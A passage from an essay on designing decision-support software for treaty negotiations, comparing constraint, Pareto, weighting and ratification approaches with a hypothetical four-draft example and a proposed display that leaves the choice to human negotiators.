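Mapping trade-offs may be the most useful of these tasks. In the dam treaty, the smaller reservoir scored only one point less than the draft the minister signed. A program could have reported that difference without assessing whether the pastures were worth a point. The acid-rain model gave negotiators this kind of information by calculating the cost of each environmental limit.

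### Five designs and their costs

A designer can treat legal and consent conditions as constraints. For example, the program could reject any draft that gives a state territory it seized by unlawful force, and require every party's parliament to approve the treaty. The first condition excludes Draft A. Of the two drafts left, C wins on the sum and the Nash product, and B wins on the worst-off rule. The main weakness is that the first condition depends on a disputed fact. The first party will say that it acted in self-defence, and if the two governments share the program, they have to agree on who decides whether it did. A constraint also covers only what somebody thought to write down. Draft C meets both conditions, and marking it as compliant could make negotiators less likely to ask about the families.

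Another design shows every undominated draft instead of a winner. A draft is dominated if another is better for some party and worse for none. Drafts A, B and C would all appear, so nobody would have to choose between the three rules for combining scores. The list can get long. If four parties' scores were unrelated, about 500 out of a million drafts would be undominated, and real treaties would probably have more because the parties' interests conflict.

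A less obvious cost of this design affects people without scores. Take a Draft D, which is the same as C except that the railway goes around the families' land. The detour costs the second party one point:

> Draft C: 7, 7, 6, 5
>
> Draft D: 7, 6, 6, 5

C dominates D, so the program deletes D. It would also delete any draft that protected outsiders but left one party worse off and no other party better off. Showing only undominated drafts gives outsiders a weight of zero, though it looks neutral because it avoids weighing the parties against each other. To prevent this, the program should let one draft dominate another only if both treat outsiders alike.

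That requires somebody to record how each draft treats outsiders, as in the design that reports concerns in words beside the scores. The entry for Draft C would record that 3,000 families lose their land and that nobody has consulted them. A language model could write a first version by listing the people each clause affects and checking who among them has a representative at the talks. A named official should then correct and sign it, partly because the model can miss people whom the file doesn't mention. Written concerns are hard to average, and the families' lawyer can dispute a sentence about the families more easily than a score of 71. But sentences are easier to skip than numbers, and officials under pressure may copy the same phrases from one draft to the next. Officials also can't correct and sign ten thousand entries, so the program has to shorten the list first, and it could remove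 a draft like D before anyone has described it.

The parties could also set the weights publicly, as European governments openly agreed on the goal of the acid-rain model. If the first three parties each have a weight of 1 and the fourth has a weight of w, the totals are:

> A: 21 + 5w
>
> B: 18 + 6w
>
> C: 20 + 5w

Draft B wins only if w is more than 3. Once the first party knows this, it will resist any higher figure, and the argument over weights will become an argument over the district. The parties should therefore agree on weights before they have any drafts, though they may still guess whom the weights will help. Publishing the weights also reveals priorities that a negotiator might want to keep secret. The agreed weights would have the parties' authority, unlike a vendor's default, but the families would still have had no part in choosing them.

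Ratification after the tool has finished leaves the decision with parliaments, but it comes late. A parliament that receives Draft C can usually only accept or reject it, and rejecting it may mean losing a ceasefire. If parliament never hears of Draft D, it can't know that the families' homes could have been saved by giving up one point. The ministry could reduce this problem by also sending parliament the drafts it rejected.

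The program should not try to predict the vote and include it in the ranking. Measured as gains over no deal, the totals of the three drafts are 10 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C. Suppose the program multiplies each by its estimate of the chance of ratification, which is 90% for A, 60% for B and 80% for C:

> A: 0.9 × 10 = 9
>
> B: 0.6 × 8 = 4.8
>
> C: 0.8 × 9 = 7.2

Draft A wins, perhaps because the governments that like it have parliaments that rarely oppose them. Ratification would then be another proxy for legitimacy, one that rewards drafts for facing little scrutiny.

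### What the negotiator would see

These designs work better together than separately, because each covers some of what the others miss. A ministry could apply the legal conditions first, keep blocked drafts visible, and show the rest with their scores and a signed note. The screen would have no total and no recommended draft:

| Draft | Scores of the four parties | Legal and consent conditions | People without a seat at the talks |
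|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 7, 5 | Blocked: gives the first party land it seized by force. See the lawyer's note | Residents change nationality. Nobody has asked them |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | No conflict found. All four parliaments must approve | Residents vote in ten years. The draft doesn't say whether those who fled may vote |
| C | 7, 7, 6, 5 | No conflict found. All four parliaments must approve | 3,000 families lose their land. Nobody has consulted them |
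| D | 7, 6, 6, 5 | No conflict found. All four parliaments must approve | The families keep their land. Residents have had no say in the settlement |

The negotiator has more to read than she would with a ranking. But she can see that Draft B leaves a question about refugees open, and that choosing between C and D means weighing one point for the second party against 3,000 homes. She could ask the second party's envoy what the detour would cost, then have the program look for a version in which the first party, which wants the railway, pays for it.
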